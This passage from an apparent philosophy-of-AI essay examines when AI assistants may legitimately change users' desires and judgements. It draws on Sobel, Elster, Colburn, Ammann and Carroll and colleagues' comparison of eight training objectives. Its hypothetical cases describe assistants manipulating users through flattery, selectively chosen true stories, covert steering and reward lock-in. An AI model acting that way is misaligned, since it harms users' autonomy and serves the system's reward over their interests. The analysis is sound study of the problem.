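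*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) argues that the approach is unworkable. Gwern's summary, in *Against utilitarianism*, reconstructs the argument as a series of alternatives. If the advisor hasn't lived the possible lives, she may lack information that only living them provides. If she lives them one after another and remembers each, she brings knowledge into the later lives that the real person wouldn't have. Someone who remembers being a concert cellist can't find out what it is like to pick up a bow for the first time. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she may reach a different verdict in each, and something else has to choose between them.

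### The order of experiences

An advisor who remembers earlier lives could reach different verdicts depending on which life she lived first, as Ana's scores show. Suppose she tries the cello and clips for two months each, then says which went better as she lived it. Two months of clips are enough to make her want clips. Suppose also that, if she starts with clips, this desire lasts through her two months of cello.

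| Order | Monthly score for the cello | Monthly score for clips | Verdict on how each went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cello, then clips | 6 | 2 | Cello |
| Clips, then cello | 1 | 2 | Clips |

She has had the same four months of experience in either order. If she judged by the desire she had at the end, she would favour clips in both orders, because both include enough clips to change her. The order would then be irrelevant here, but only because her judgement would rest on the desire whose authority is in dispute.

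The advisor is imaginary, so no company can control what she sees, but nobody can consult her either. A company that set out to serve Ana's informed desires would have to estimate them, most likely by letting her or similar people try the options. An assistant that scored better when Ana chose clips would have an incentive to play her the clips first if that made her more likely to choose them. It could do this without lying or withholding anything, and she would still end up with all the relevant experience. Feeds already rank what people see, which determines the order they see it in.

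The company could check for this by randomly assigning people to one order or the other. If both groups reached the same verdict, the order probably didn't determine it. If they disagreed, as the two versions of Ana do, the company would know it had a problem, but full-information theory would give it no way to choose between the verdicts. Someone could argue for cello first because it leaves Ana more like herself when she starts the clips. But that argument relies on the authority of her original desires, so someone would again have to justify choosing the date at which her desires count.

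Gwern argues that Sobel's objection depends on requiring an advisor who never makes a mistake, and people make useful comparisons all the time without meeting that standard. A reader of Gwern's summary suggests that if equally well-informed versions of a person recommend different lives, perhaps neither life is better for her. This is plausible when she is choosing between careers in the arts and in business, but less reassuring when a company chose the order, because the company could create the disagreement and then point out that nothing had shown the clips to be worse.

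Sobel also describes subjectivists who avoid the comparison by scoring each life on the desires satisfied and frustrated within it. No single person then has to take in both lives, and the order in which someone experiences them no longer matters. But Ana's two years then score 94 and 72 again, which is the result idealisation might have prevented.

Considered judgement has some of the same problems. Dorsey requires that people fully consider what a thing is like, which takes time, so they have to consider some things before others. Someone who hears the case for clips first may treat the case for the cello as a list of objections to answer. Requiring coherence doesn't determine the order either. Kelley's philosopher can restore coherence by concluding that reading and teaching are good for him after all, or that being a philosopher isn't. An assistant that helped him think it over could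 influence which belief he gave up.

### When a system changes the judgement itself

The proposal's larger weakness is that AI systems can change people's judgements as well as their desires. For example, the assistant might persuade Ana in January that the cello isn't good for her by telling her, truthfully, that she has a wrist condition that long practice would make permanent. It could instead show her ten true stories of adults who gave up in misery and none of adults who loved it. Or it could tell her that someone with her ear doesn't need lessons, and praise her insight whenever she complains about practising.

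All three leave Ana believing that she should give up the cello. Evidence that flattering chatbots make people surer that they are in the right suggests that the third, flattery, could work, at least for a while. Full consideration would undo the selective stories, because it would include the learners who succeeded. It might not undo the flattery, because by the time Ana fully considers the cello, she may be so sure of her own taste that she is no longer moved by the other considerations.

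An assistant would have an incentive to change Ana's judgement if its developers rewarded it for her considered approval each month. Carroll and colleagues' model covers beliefs as well as desires, so their theorem about long horizons also applies here, provided that a changed Ana would give higher approval on average. Making judgement the target instead of desire would therefore not remove the incentive to change Ana, but the assistant would have reason to change her judgement rather than her desires.

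Considered judgement might still be a safer standard if judgements were harder to change than desires. Raibley (2013) observes in *Values, Agency, and Welfare* that people can raise their desire satisfaction by cultivating desires for things they already have or can easily get, but he thinks that what someone really cares about is harder to manipulate. Even so, an assistant that planned far enough ahead could gain by changing the user slowly.

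Raibley's notion of valuing also demands more than judgement. It requires a stable liking or care for an activity, and a disposition to see that attitude as part of who one is. A belief that the activity is good typically accompanies valuing but isn't enough for it. An assistant could convince someone that clips are good for their concentration in a single confident paragraph, whereas coming to care about clips in this way could take years. Judgement may therefore be harder to shift than desire in some cases and much easier in others, which is a reason to prefer Raibley's standard to Dorsey's if the aim is to resist manipulation.

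### Good reasons and objective standards

A defender of considered judgement can reply that judgements should respond to reasons. If Ana gives up the cello because of her wrist and then learns that the scan belonged to another patient, she ought to reconsider. No such requirement applies to her craving for clips, which can persist whatever she learns. So giving her a good reason to change her judgement differs in principle from changing it in a way that bypasses her reasons. The wrist diagnosis, if true, is a good reason to give up the cello, while constant praise isn't a reason at all. The ten stories are a harder case, since each is some evidence about adult learners and the assistant's fault is what it left out.

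This reply seems right about why flattery is objectionable, but it depends on what makes a reason good. If a good reason is one that shows what is worth doing, regardless of what anyone thinks, then the theory relies on a standard of value that doesn't come from Ana, which is what judgement subjectivism was supposed to avoid. If a good reason is whatever Ana accepts as one, an assistant could teach her to accept bad ones, such as "you'll only ever be average at it".

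Sobel's distinction between procedural and substantive idealisation suggests a position between these. A substantive idealisation requires people to want what is worth wanting. A procedural one improves how they form their attitudes, for instance by removing contradictions and false beliefs, without ruling out any particular result. Sobel adds that the procedure must reveal a person's real concerns. A theory that counted only what people wanted on Tuesdays would also rule out no particular result, but it would be arbitrary.

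Facts about wrists are objective, but they aren't facts about value, so a subjectivist can require Ana's beliefs about her wrist to be true. A subjectivist can also require a fair sample of stories. With these requirements, a subjectivist could condemn selective information and most flattery, but not an assistant that used only true and balanced information, appealed to things Ana already cared about, and convinced her that she would be happier with clips. I don't think a subjectivist should condemn that assistant, provided that Ana knew what it was doing.

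David Enoch, quoted by a commenter on Gwern's summary, asks why a subjectivist should idealise people's attitudes at all. We keep a watch charged because its reading is meant to match the time. If the reading determined the time, a flat battery couldn't make it wrong. Similarly, if Ana's attitudes determine what is good for her, it is unclear why they need improving. As Kelley explains it, Dorsey answers that her actual values have the authority, and that what she would believe under better conditions shows what those values are. That works well for a belief based on a mix-up over scans, but less well if months of conversation have given her new values, because the procedure would then reveal the new values quite accurately.

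In *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, Wall and Sobel (2025) discuss a test, defended by Wall, that classes a theory as subjective because of the role it gives to attitudes for which the person has no warrant. Someone's liking for chocolate needs no justification, for example, but a subjectivist still counts it. A stricter reply would count only judgements backed by good reasons, which by this test would move the theory towards objectivism. The theory would also have trouble with Ana's original love of the cello, which she may be no better able to justify than her taste for clips.

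### Preferences as evidence

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept that reasons matter but don't ask AI systems to find each user's true judgement. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach, the view that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences and that AI systems should satisfy those preferences too. On their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values. A preference can therefore be evidence of what someone values, but it is sometimes poor evidence.

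The usual mathematics hides this. A common model of choice gives option c the probability

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)]),

where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of choosing c, and β measures how reliably the person chooses what is best for her by that measure. With β at zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best option. The formula for reward models, which turns two answers' scores into the probability that an annotator picks one of them, is the case with two options and β set to 1.

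Reversing the signs of both β and U leaves every probability unchanged, so Ana's clicks fit equally well whether she is good at getting what she wants or systematically gets what she doesn't want. Nobody believes the second description, but the clicks alone don't rule it out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler models of people doesn't rule it out either. It is less absurd to suppose that Ana values the cello and clicks on clips out of habit. To represent that, a system would need some grasp of the concepts she uses to assess her life, such as "worthwhile" or "a waste of time", and of cases where she can't put two values on one scale.

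Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose that, because a person's preferences change and conflict, an assistant should follow standards suited to its social role rather than those preferences. For a general-purpose assistant, that standard is the ideal of a good assistant. They think everyone with a stake in these standards should negotiate them. They present this as a research agenda and don't claim a decisive argument for it.

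One such standard might be that an assistant must not set out to change what users care about without telling them. This would bear directly on step 5 because it concerns permission and doesn't depend on whether clips have become valuable. Ana's assistant couldn't meet the standard by making her glad of the change afterwards. It would have to change the standard by influencing the people who negotiate it. That would be difficult for a single assistant, but perhaps not for a company with millions of users, which would probably also take part in the negotiation.

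If Ana had come to crave clips some other way and now judged them good for her, the assistant would still have a decision to make under this standard when she asked for another clip in month six. A good human assistant who remembered January might mention the cello once, ask whether she had given it up on purpose, and then play the clip.

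## Whether induced preferences are adaptive preferences

Step 5 of the argument is that the assistant was entitled to give Ana a craving it could satisfy. Someone who rejects this step can believe everything she says about enjoying the clips and still object to how she came to want them. Philosophers have long debated whether a preference's history can disqualify it, mostly in connection with adaptive preferences. These form when people with limited options come to want what they can get, often unconsciously.

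### The fox and the grapes

In an old fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes declares them sour and stops wanting them. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, uses the fable against utilitarians who judge a distribution by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, nobody loses anything if the fox gets no grapes. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he is sure he won't get any, so Elster concludes in the title chapter, *Sour grapes* (reissued 2016), that the fox's preferences can hardly justify leaving him without them.

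Step 5 is circular in the same way. Ana wants clips in month six because the assistant set out to supply her with clips, so her wanting them can hardly justify its doing so. The craving may still have value, and changing her may not have been wrong, but the company needs some other justification for it.

In a preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes*, Richard Holton picks out two more objections from the book. The first is that if people's wants adapted perfectly to whatever they had, every policy would satisfy them, so aiming to satisfy wants would not help us choose between policies. The second is that the fox, although he has made the best of things, would have done better with the grapes.

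Elster doesn't object to every adjustment of desires to circumstances. A Stoic or a Buddhist may deliberately train himself to want only what he can have, which Elster calls character planning. The fox in the fable of the sour grapes doesn't plan the change in his desires. A drive working "behind his back" adjusts them to his situation. Elster later thought he had been too enthusiastic about people's ability to choose their own characters, because some states become harder to reach when people try to reach them, as when an insomniac tries to fall asleep.

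### Covert influence

It is hard to say exactly how the fox differs from the Stoic. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three proposals in Elster's work and rejects them all:

- Adaptation is a purely causal process. But character planning has causes too.
- Adaptation is unconscious. But so is the process that makes people hungry or sleepy, and eating lunch is no threat to anyone's autonomy.
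- In character planning, a person's preferences about her own preferences shape the rest. Colburn answers with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband wants not to wash the dishes, but also wants not to have such disobedient wants. If the second preference suppresses the first, she hardly becomes more autonomous.

Colburn thinks autonomy consists in deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. A person decides for herself only if she would endorse her values on reflection and her reflection is independent. Covert influence destroys this independence. Colburn calls an influence covert if it can explain a person's commitments only while hidden from her.

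He borrows an example in which a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. The audience comes out wanting ice cream and thinks this is because ice cream is nice. Once they learn about the adverts, they have to explain their desire differently. Either they find reasons of their own for wanting ice cream, or they disown the desire and it becomes an unwelcome craving. Similarly, the fox can't go on thinking that the grapes are sour once he realises that his only reason is that he can't reach them, whereas the Stoic can know everything about how he changed himself and still keep his new desires.

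By this standard, nothing covert happened to the Ana whose old love of rhythm drew her to an unfamiliar drumming tradition. She could learn exactly what the assistant did and still give the same reasons for wanting clips. The other Ana, whom the assistant hooked with unpredictable timing and interrupted tunes, would say she just likes the music, while an observer would cite the schedule of the clips to explain why she wants them.

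However, the schedule might keep most of its effect even if Ana knew about it. Many gamblers know that slot machines pay out at random and keep playing. Disclosure would do more to threaten her belief that she has decided for herself how to spend her evenings, so Colburn's test catches that belief more reliably than the craving. He presents the absence of covert influence as necessary for independence but doesn't claim that it is sufficient, so a craving could pass his test and still be objectionable.

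### Deprivation and flourishing

The economist Amartya Sen was concerned with people who live with deprivation for years. They may limit their desires to what seems realistic and take pleasure in small comforts. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, adaptation can make people more satisfied than their circumstances warrant. A government that relied on their reported satisfaction might wrongly conclude that they needed no help.

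The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women who put up with violence at home, or with lower pay than men, because they see no alternative. She thinks governments should secure central capabilities, such as bodily health and safety from assault, for everyone, including people who don't ask for them.

The philosopher Serene Khader worries that such accounts portray these women as mere victims. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) treats them as agents who make reasonable choices among poor options. She faults a preference for not leading to a flourishing life, and doesn't question the autonomy of the person who has it. For example, a mother who always eats last so that her children have enough may have thought hard about it. Her preference is still bad for her health, which is a reason to offer the family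 more food but not to doubt her ability to think.

### Three tests, applied to Ana and Ravi

These discussions suggest three tests of a preference: how it arose, what kind of life it leads to, and whether the person would endorse it if they learned its origin. Ana's case alone doesn't show how much the tests' results can differ, so it helps to consider a patient as well.

Ravi, a hypothetical sprinter, can never compete again because of a knee injury. He thinks about little except a comeback and is miserable. Every evening he talks to a therapy assistant. Without telling him, it asks more and more about the children he coaches, changes the subject when he mentions racing, and occasionally remarks that racing is rather vain. After four months, he wants to coach, has lost interest in racing and says it was always shallow.

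Ravi is much more like the fox than Ana is. He can't have what he wanted, his desire for it has faded without his noticing why, and he now has a low opinion of it. His new preference therefore fails a test based on history. Yet many people would be more comfortable with what happened to Ravi than to Ana, because only his ambition was impossible.

Ravi's change passes the flourishing test, since he can build a good life around coaching. Ana's probably passes too, since a woman who spends her evenings on music clips can still have friends, good health and a job she likes. Her craving would fail the test if it crowded these out, but otherwise the test doesn't settle whether the assistant should have changed her. Khader developed her approach to determine when outsiders should intervene on behalf of people living in deprivation, and losing a hobby doesn't amount to deprivation.

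If Ravi learned what the assistant had done, he might say that he was glad to be a coach but furious that it had handled him like that. He would be endorsing the preference and rejecting the process, and only his view of the process bears directly on step 5. His view of the preference is a better guide to what the assistant should do next, which is presumably to help him coach.

The case looks different if Ravi asks for the change. Suppose he has tried to give up on racing and can't, so he asks the assistant to wean him off the ambition gradually, without pointing out when it is doing so. Colburn considers a similar case, in which someone who has failed to change himself by open means turns to a master of covert techniques. The decision to use the techniques is his own, even though they stay hidden from him.

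| Case | How it arose | What it leads to | Endorsement on learning its origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, drawn by her love of rhythm | Nothing covert | Compatible with a good life | Likely |
| Ana, hooked by the schedule | At least partly covert | Compatible with a good life, unless clips take over | Uncertain |
| Ravi, steered without knowing | Covert | A better life than before | Likely for coaching, doubtful for the method |
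| Ravi, at his own request | Covert methods, open decision | A better life than before | Likely for both |

Ravi's request also has to be based on true information. If the assistant told him that his knee would never recover when a surgeon could have repaired it, his decision would be open but misinformed.

### Whether adaptation is the problem

People often adapt their preferences to their options, and much of this looks sensible. A student who fails to get into medical school may train as a nurse and come to prefer nursing. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Bruckner distinguishes these from irrational ones by the person's own appraisal of the preference. On this view, the nurse's preference is rational if she stands by it when she thinks about it, even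 if she would never have considered nursing had medical school accepted her.

Whether this approach would protect Ana depends on how demanding the appraisal is. Requiring her to know everything relevant about both lives would bring back the problems of the Ideal Advisor. But if a quick "yes, I like clips" were enough, almost any craving would pass. Asking her after she has learned about the schedule is a middle option, which is why the third test requires her to know where the preference came from.

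Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, proposes a different way to tell good adaptation from bad. He argues that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes does not. The fox presumably still likes other sweet fruit, so his distaste for these grapes doesn't fit with the rest of what he wants. By this test, a preference could count as bad adaptation if an assistant induced it and left the person's other desires alone. The test would work less well if the assistant talked to Ana every day and gradually brought the rest of her tastes into line with the new preference.

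Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are bad, this can't be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are bad. A comparison makes his claim plausible. Suppose two women both want to obey violent husbands. One adapted to a marriage she couldn't leave, while the other had plenty of money and friends and got the desire from a book. If the first woman's preference is a poor guide to her good, the second's seems to be as well, even though she wasn't adapting to a lack of options.

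A defender of the concept could reply that adaptation is at least a useful warning sign, because an adapted desire may disappear when the options improve. If someone lowered the vine, the fox might discover that he likes grapes after all. If a new operation could repair Ravi's knee and he immediately wanted to race again, that would show his old ambition had been dormant. This check is worth making, but it gives no result for Ana, because she could have picked up the cello at any time.

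Calling a preference adaptive can also be a way to dismiss what the person who has it says. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes raises this objection on behalf of disabled people. Many say that they are content with their lives, but non-disabled listeners may explain this away as making the best of a bad situation. Nothing the person says can then count against that explanation, because the listener treats more contentment as more adaptation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* warns against the related mistake of defining disability as harmful, which settles in advance whether it makes people worse off. People could dismiss induced preferences in the same way. If a housebound man says that his evenings with a chatbot make him happier, someone who replies "that's just the app talking" is dismissing his account of his own life. He might be right about his life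 even if the company was wrong to make the chatbot as endearing as possible.

To discount a preference without dismissing the person, Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, distinguishes adaptive preferences that are an unreliable guide to a person's interests from those that are an unreliable guide to just policy. Begon considers both kinds nonautonomous but only the first irrational. Suppose a wheelchair user has come to prefer reading at home because the town library has no ramp. Her preference may be rational, and a friend who wants to please her should bring her books, but the council can't use it to justify not building the ramp.

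The same distinction applies to Ana. Her craving can be a good guide to what she would enjoy this evening without giving the company a defence for having produced it. This distinction explains which uses of a preference its history can rule out better than a general rule against adaptive preferences does, and it applies equally to preferences that involve no adaptation to scarcity.

### How Ana differs from the fox

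Ana's assistant reversed the usual direction of adaptation. The fox came to think less of grapes he couldn't reach, whereas Ana came to crave something plentiful while the cello was still available to her. According to Colburn, Elster thought that adaptation usually downgrades the options people can't have, while character planning usually upgrades the ones they can. By that rough guide, Ana's change looks like character planning, although she didn't plan it.

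An assistant could also create real sour grapes without removing any option, because the preferences in Elster's examples depend on people believing that an option is unavailable. If the assistant told Ana that nobody who starts as an adult ever plays well, she might decide that the cello had never really suited her. Friends and teachers can do this too, but an assistant she consults about everything could supply both her belief about what is possible and the alternative she turns to.

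Probably nobody profits when the fox gives up on the grapes, but the company behind Ana's assistant earns more if she watches more. Employers also benefit when badly paid women expect no better, so this isn't unique to AI. It matters because a party that profits from a change has a reason to see it as an improvement. But a conflict of interest doesn't make the change illegitimate. A piano teacher profits when her pupils come to love the piano, and their love of it is still legitimate.

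The fox's drive is also nobody's fault, whereas developers built Ana's assistant, chose its reward and could change it. They may never have intended to change her desires. Experiments with simulated users showed that training on approval can produce manipulation nobody intended. But once the developers can see that their system has such effects, leaving it running is a choice. The literature on adaptive preferences mostly concerns how much weight to give a preference that already exists. Step 5 concerns the conduct of whoever produced the preference, so a theory of legitimacy also has to cover how the preference was produced.

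### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Nora Ammann's work on what she calls the value change problem attempts such a theory. In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) begins by arguing that people's values really do change. People may replace a value, as when a meat-eater becomes a vegetarian for moral reasons, or add one, such as compassion alongside courage. They may also refine one, as when someone who thought honesty meant not saying false things comes to think that it also forbids misleading people with true ones. Ammann counts a change as genuine only if it could have gone differently. Otherwise, it may be the unfolding of a value the person already held, much as a revealed desire comes from a disposition the person already had.

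Ammann's main argument is that people have limited minds and can't already have a view of every situation they will meet, so they must sometimes form new values. This doesn't quite follow, because a new view may come from an old disposition. A dispositional theorist can therefore accept many of Ammann's cases without accepting that anything has become more or less valuable. Her more gradual cases are harder to explain this way. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might come to think that only a strong state can keep the peace. It is doubtful that the child was disposed towards one of these views from the start.

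If values change, a system that simply protects people's current values will sometimes get things wrong. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper from the same project, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value changes nor prevent legitimate ones. It holds that legitimacy depends on how a change comes about, not on whether the new values are better. The criterion it proposes is self-determination, which includes how far the person can slow, stop or redirect the change as it happens.

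Three people who come to love jazz illustrate the criterion. The first suspects there is something in jazz he can't yet hear, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration, which means working towards a value one only partly grasps. The second joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. The third had no particular interest in jazz until a recommender kept showing them videos about it. The first change looks legitimate and the second doesn't. The third is in between, because nobody coerced the viewer, but they didn't seek out the change and may have watched compulsively.

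Legitimacy therefore comes in degrees. If Ana came to love the drumming clips by listening closely, her change is close to the first case. If the schedule got her hooked, her change is less legitimate than the third case, because the method works by making it harder to stop. Ravi's change is also hard to call legitimate when the assistant steers him secretly, since he can't redirect a process he doesn't know about. This seems right even if he ends up happier. Accepting the criterion means giving up some good results, since it would rule out even secretly making everyone in the world peaceful.

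The ability to stop can't be essential, however, because parents can't reverse their decision after a month. The change in their values is legitimate mostly because they chose to begin. But people also begin things without understanding them, as new members of a cult do. A plausible version of the criterion would consider how freely someone began, how well they understood what might happen, and how easily they could leave, and would let strength in one make up for some weakness in another. That leaves plenty of room for disagreement over particular cases, and Ammann offers self-determination only as a starting point.

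Preventing legitimate change can also harm people. Suppose Ana had at first wanted only clips but faintly suspected that she might be missing something in longer pieces. An assistant that served only the tastes she had when she signed up would keep playing clips and never mention a cello recital. It would not manipulate her, but it would make her less likely to explore that suspicion.

Measurement can make this worse. Once a school grades its pupils, teachers and pupils pay more attention to what the grades capture and less to things like curiosity, so they are less likely to notice that the grades leave anything out. A recommender that optimises a fixed list of Ana's interests could narrow her attention in the same way, and the better it optimised, the less often she would meet a surprise that might lead her to revise the list. This is a plausible mechanism more than a measured effect, but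 it does show that freezing someone's preferences isn't a neutral alternative to shaping them.

### Endorsement that the system has shaped

Two of the tests depend on what the person would say. Bruckner relies on her own appraisal of the preference, and endorsement on learning its origin relies on her reaction to the facts. Self-determination also seems to give her approval some weight. But an assistant that can change Ana's judgement could secure her approval too, for instance by persuading her that worrying about origins is snobbish. When someone then explained the schedule, she would say she didn't mind.

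Friedman's example shows why this answer can't settle the matter. The woman who wants to have only obedient desires endorses obedience, but her upbringing produced the endorsement too. Colburn suggests that she may even have formed the endorsement by adapting to a society with few opportunities for independent women. Approval of a desire also has a history, and if that history is covert, the approval can't make up for the covert history of the desire.

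It is more useful to treat endorsement as evidence that a change was legitimate. Suppose 80% of people who developed a taste freely would endorse it on learning how they acquired it, compared with 30% of those in whom a system installed it. If the two histories are equally likely to begin with, a person's endorsement raises the probability that she developed the taste freely from 50% to about 73%. Now suppose the system also influences people's judgements, so that 75% of the second group endorse the taste. Endorsement then raises the probability to only about 52%. The figures are invented, but endorsement is always weak evidence if the system would have secured it whether or not the change was legitimate.

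Other people shape all of our endorsements, so an unshaped endorsement is too much to require. Parents who give their daughter violin lessons, for example, usually also teach her to be proud of playing. A more reasonable test is whether the endorsement came from the same source as the desire, and whether that source needed the person's approval. Ana's approval would count for more if she gave it after a month without the assistant, having heard about the schedule from someone with no stake in her answer. It would count for still more if she had friends who disliked the clips and felt free to say so. Even then, the assistant's influence might not have worn off, since a deep enough change would survive a month's break.

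Asking Ana in January, before the change, avoids this problem but creates another, because she doesn't yet know what it is like to want clips. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change people in ways they can't fully imagine beforehand. A craving for music clips is probably easier to imagine than parenthood, so Ana's consent could be reasonably well informed. The assistant would still have to ask before it started to influence her, because consent given after weeks of flattery would have the same defect as approval given in December.

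Ana's disapproval doesn't need the same scrutiny as her approval. If she hears about the schedule and wants to be rid of the craving, the assistant should help her, even if nobody has established where her disapproval came from.

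## Building an answer into the system's objective

The developers of Ana's assistant can't wait for philosophers to agree. To train it, they need an objective that scores its possible actions, and if the score depends on what Ana wants, they have to decide which of her desires to use. Developers who train on clicks have made that decision, even if they don't think of it that way.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in their 2024 paper, using their model in which a system can change a person's cognitive state.

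### Eight objectives

In the table, r(θ, t) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to step t, and each sum covers all H steps. The system maximises the expected value of the sum. EU(θ, π) is the expected total when a person in state θ scores every step of policy π.

| Objective | What the system aims for | Whose dispositions count | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t) | The person's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
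| Final reward | Σ r(θ_H, t) | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Σ r(θ₀, t) | The person's at the start | Locks in old desires, or pursues them at her later expense |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ given inaction) · r(θ, t) | Those she would have had without the system | Can't help her improve on that course, and can still push her off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t), using only policies that leave the probabilities of θ₀, …, θ_(H−1) as they are under inaction | The person's at each moment, provided the system hasn't altered them | Often permits little beyond inaction |
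| Myopic reward | r(θₜ, t) for the present step only | The person's right now | Still rewards influence that pays at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(θ*, t) | One chosen cognitive state, θ* | Somebody has to choose θ* |
| Unanimity (ParetoUD) | EU(θ, π) ≥ EU(θ, inaction) for every reachable θ, with no other such policy better for one θ and at least as good for the rest | Those of every self she could become | Often permits only inaction |

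Real-time reward resembles a non-rigid reading of a dispositional theory, since it scores each month by what Ana desires that month. Initial and final reward resemble rigid readings, one fixed to her desires at the start and the other to her desires at the end. Privileged reward resembles idealisation. Carroll and colleagues' examples of it include correcting for cognitive biases and Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

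A developer can use one of these objectives without believing the matching theory of value. Someone who trains on initial reward may think that Ana's later desires would be just as good a guide to what is valuable, but that an assistant should not be permitted to produce them. The constrained objective also makes most sense as a view about permission, because whatever Ana wants at each moment counts, but the assistant may not alter the course of her wants.

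An assistant maximising real-time or final reward would choose the clips for Ana, while one maximising initial reward would choose the cello. Natural-shifts reward also leads to the cello if she would have kept wanting it without the assistant. A myopic assistant would choose the cello too, since it scores 6 to the clips' 2 in the first month and every month after.

The constrained objective rules out the clips, but it might also rule out good cello teaching. Suppose Ana would probably have lost interest by the summer if she had practised alone. An assistant that kept her interested would change the course of her desires, which the constraint forbids even if she is grateful.

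### The poet and the locked-in conspiracy theorist

Initial reward can give a system a reason to change what someone wants, even though the objective ignores any such change and so seems like an obvious way to protect people. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example they adapt from Parfit.

Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he became a poet, he would hate it and score each step of that life at −10. Suppose that by his original ambition, each step as a poet is worth 10 and each step of his ordinary life is worth 0. Ten steps of poetry are then worth 100 by his original ambition and −100 by the desires he has while living through them. An assistant that maximises initial reward will turn him into a poet and keep him one. It would do the same if he hated poetry a hundred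 times as much, because the total by his original ambition would still be 100.

Derek's hatred of poetry is a side effect of giving him what he wanted, and the assistant has no incentive to cause it. Myopic reward has the same result. So does natural-shifts reward, because Derek would have kept his ambition if the assistant had left him alone. Under final reward, the best policy is to encourage him at every step except the last, presumably because he longs for poetry again once the encouragement stops, and then approves in retrospect of the life he hated.

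Carroll and colleagues count all of this as undesirable. Someone who thinks a great ambition can be worth years of unhappiness might disagree about Derek. It is harder to defend an assistant that would keep encouraging him no matter how often he asked it to stop.

Initial reward can also prevent changes that people would welcome. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers record what he wants. The best policy under this objective is then to show him conspiracy content forever. If he drifts back to his old self, the assistant should show him more until he is a conspiracy theorist again, even though he no longer wants it. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months wouldn't necessarily help, because if the assistant has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will say he wants to stay one.

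A therapy chatbot could do something similar. In another of their examples, developers fit a reward model to a user called Charlie while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, then train the chatbot to score well on that model over long conversations. The chatbot may encourage those patterns even if Charlie was about to start questioning them.

Carroll and colleagues also imagine a robot that helps a person play *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game in which each dish takes three onions and one plate. The player cares about the team's score, but also enjoys handling onions to degree θ and plates to degree 1 − θ, and enjoys each task more after doing it. Someone who loves only onions (θ = 1) can get 3 units of enjoyment from a dish, while someone who loves only plates (θ = 0) can get 1. A robot that maximises real-time reward may therefore block a plate-lover from reaching the plates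 until he gives up and acquires a taste for onions. A robot that maximises initial reward may stop him from ever putting an onion in a pot, in case he starts to like it, even when the onion would have raised the team's score.

No objective that favors one of a person's selves over another does well in both Bob's case and Derek's. Real-time reward leaves Derek alone but turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Initial, natural-shifts and myopic reward leave Bob alone, provided he starts as his original self, but push Derek into poetry. Final reward interferes with both men. The constrained objective and the unanimity requirement leave both men alone because they have the assistant do nothing.

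### Why unanimity often permits only inaction

Carroll and colleagues designed the unanimity requirement to allow influence when it is clearly good. Each self the person could become judges the whole course of events by its own standards, and the system may follow a policy only if none of these selves would have preferred inaction. If several policies pass, the system picks one such that no other passing policy would be better for some self and worse for none. Inaction always passes because every self judges it equal to the baseline.

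Bob's original self scores inaction at 10 and conspiracy content at −100, so by that self's scores, each showing lowers the total by 110 compared with doing nothing. The original self judges the later steps too, so no later benefit can make up for this, and nothing that includes even one showing can pass.

That seems right for Bob, but Carroll and colleagues give the same numbers to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa when an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy, she wishes the trainer would nudge her even when she is tired. The tired Diana has a veto, so the trainer can't nudge her.

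The veto can also block ordinary help, for an odd reason. Suppose that without help Ana would practise the cello alone, which scores 4 a month by her original desire. A clip-loving Ana would score the same evenings at 2, because they would leave some time for clips. Helping her with the cello scores 6 by the original desire and 1 by the clip-loving one. The assistant may not help her, because the clip-loving Ana would lose a unit a month. But that Ana will exist only if the assistant creates her, and she gets a veto only because it could. An assistant unable to change Ana's desires would be free to teach her. So the more ways a system has of changing people, the more possible selves can block anything useful it does.

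Unanimity also does not guarantee a good result when it permits action. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks one, because he always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so that he drinks two. The unanimity requirement recommends this because every possible self prefers that he drink more. Yet his own score for each day falls from −1 to −5, because he is now anxious and missing a higher target.

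Carroll and colleagues say that if no action is unambiguously good, developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all. That is reasonable advice for a feed, but it would be a strange conclusion about a trainer or a teacher, whose purpose is to change people.

### Penalising shifts in preference

Two methods from 2022 are meant to protect people's preferences without anyone having to say which preferences are good. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed that companies predict, before releasing a new recommender, how it would change its users.

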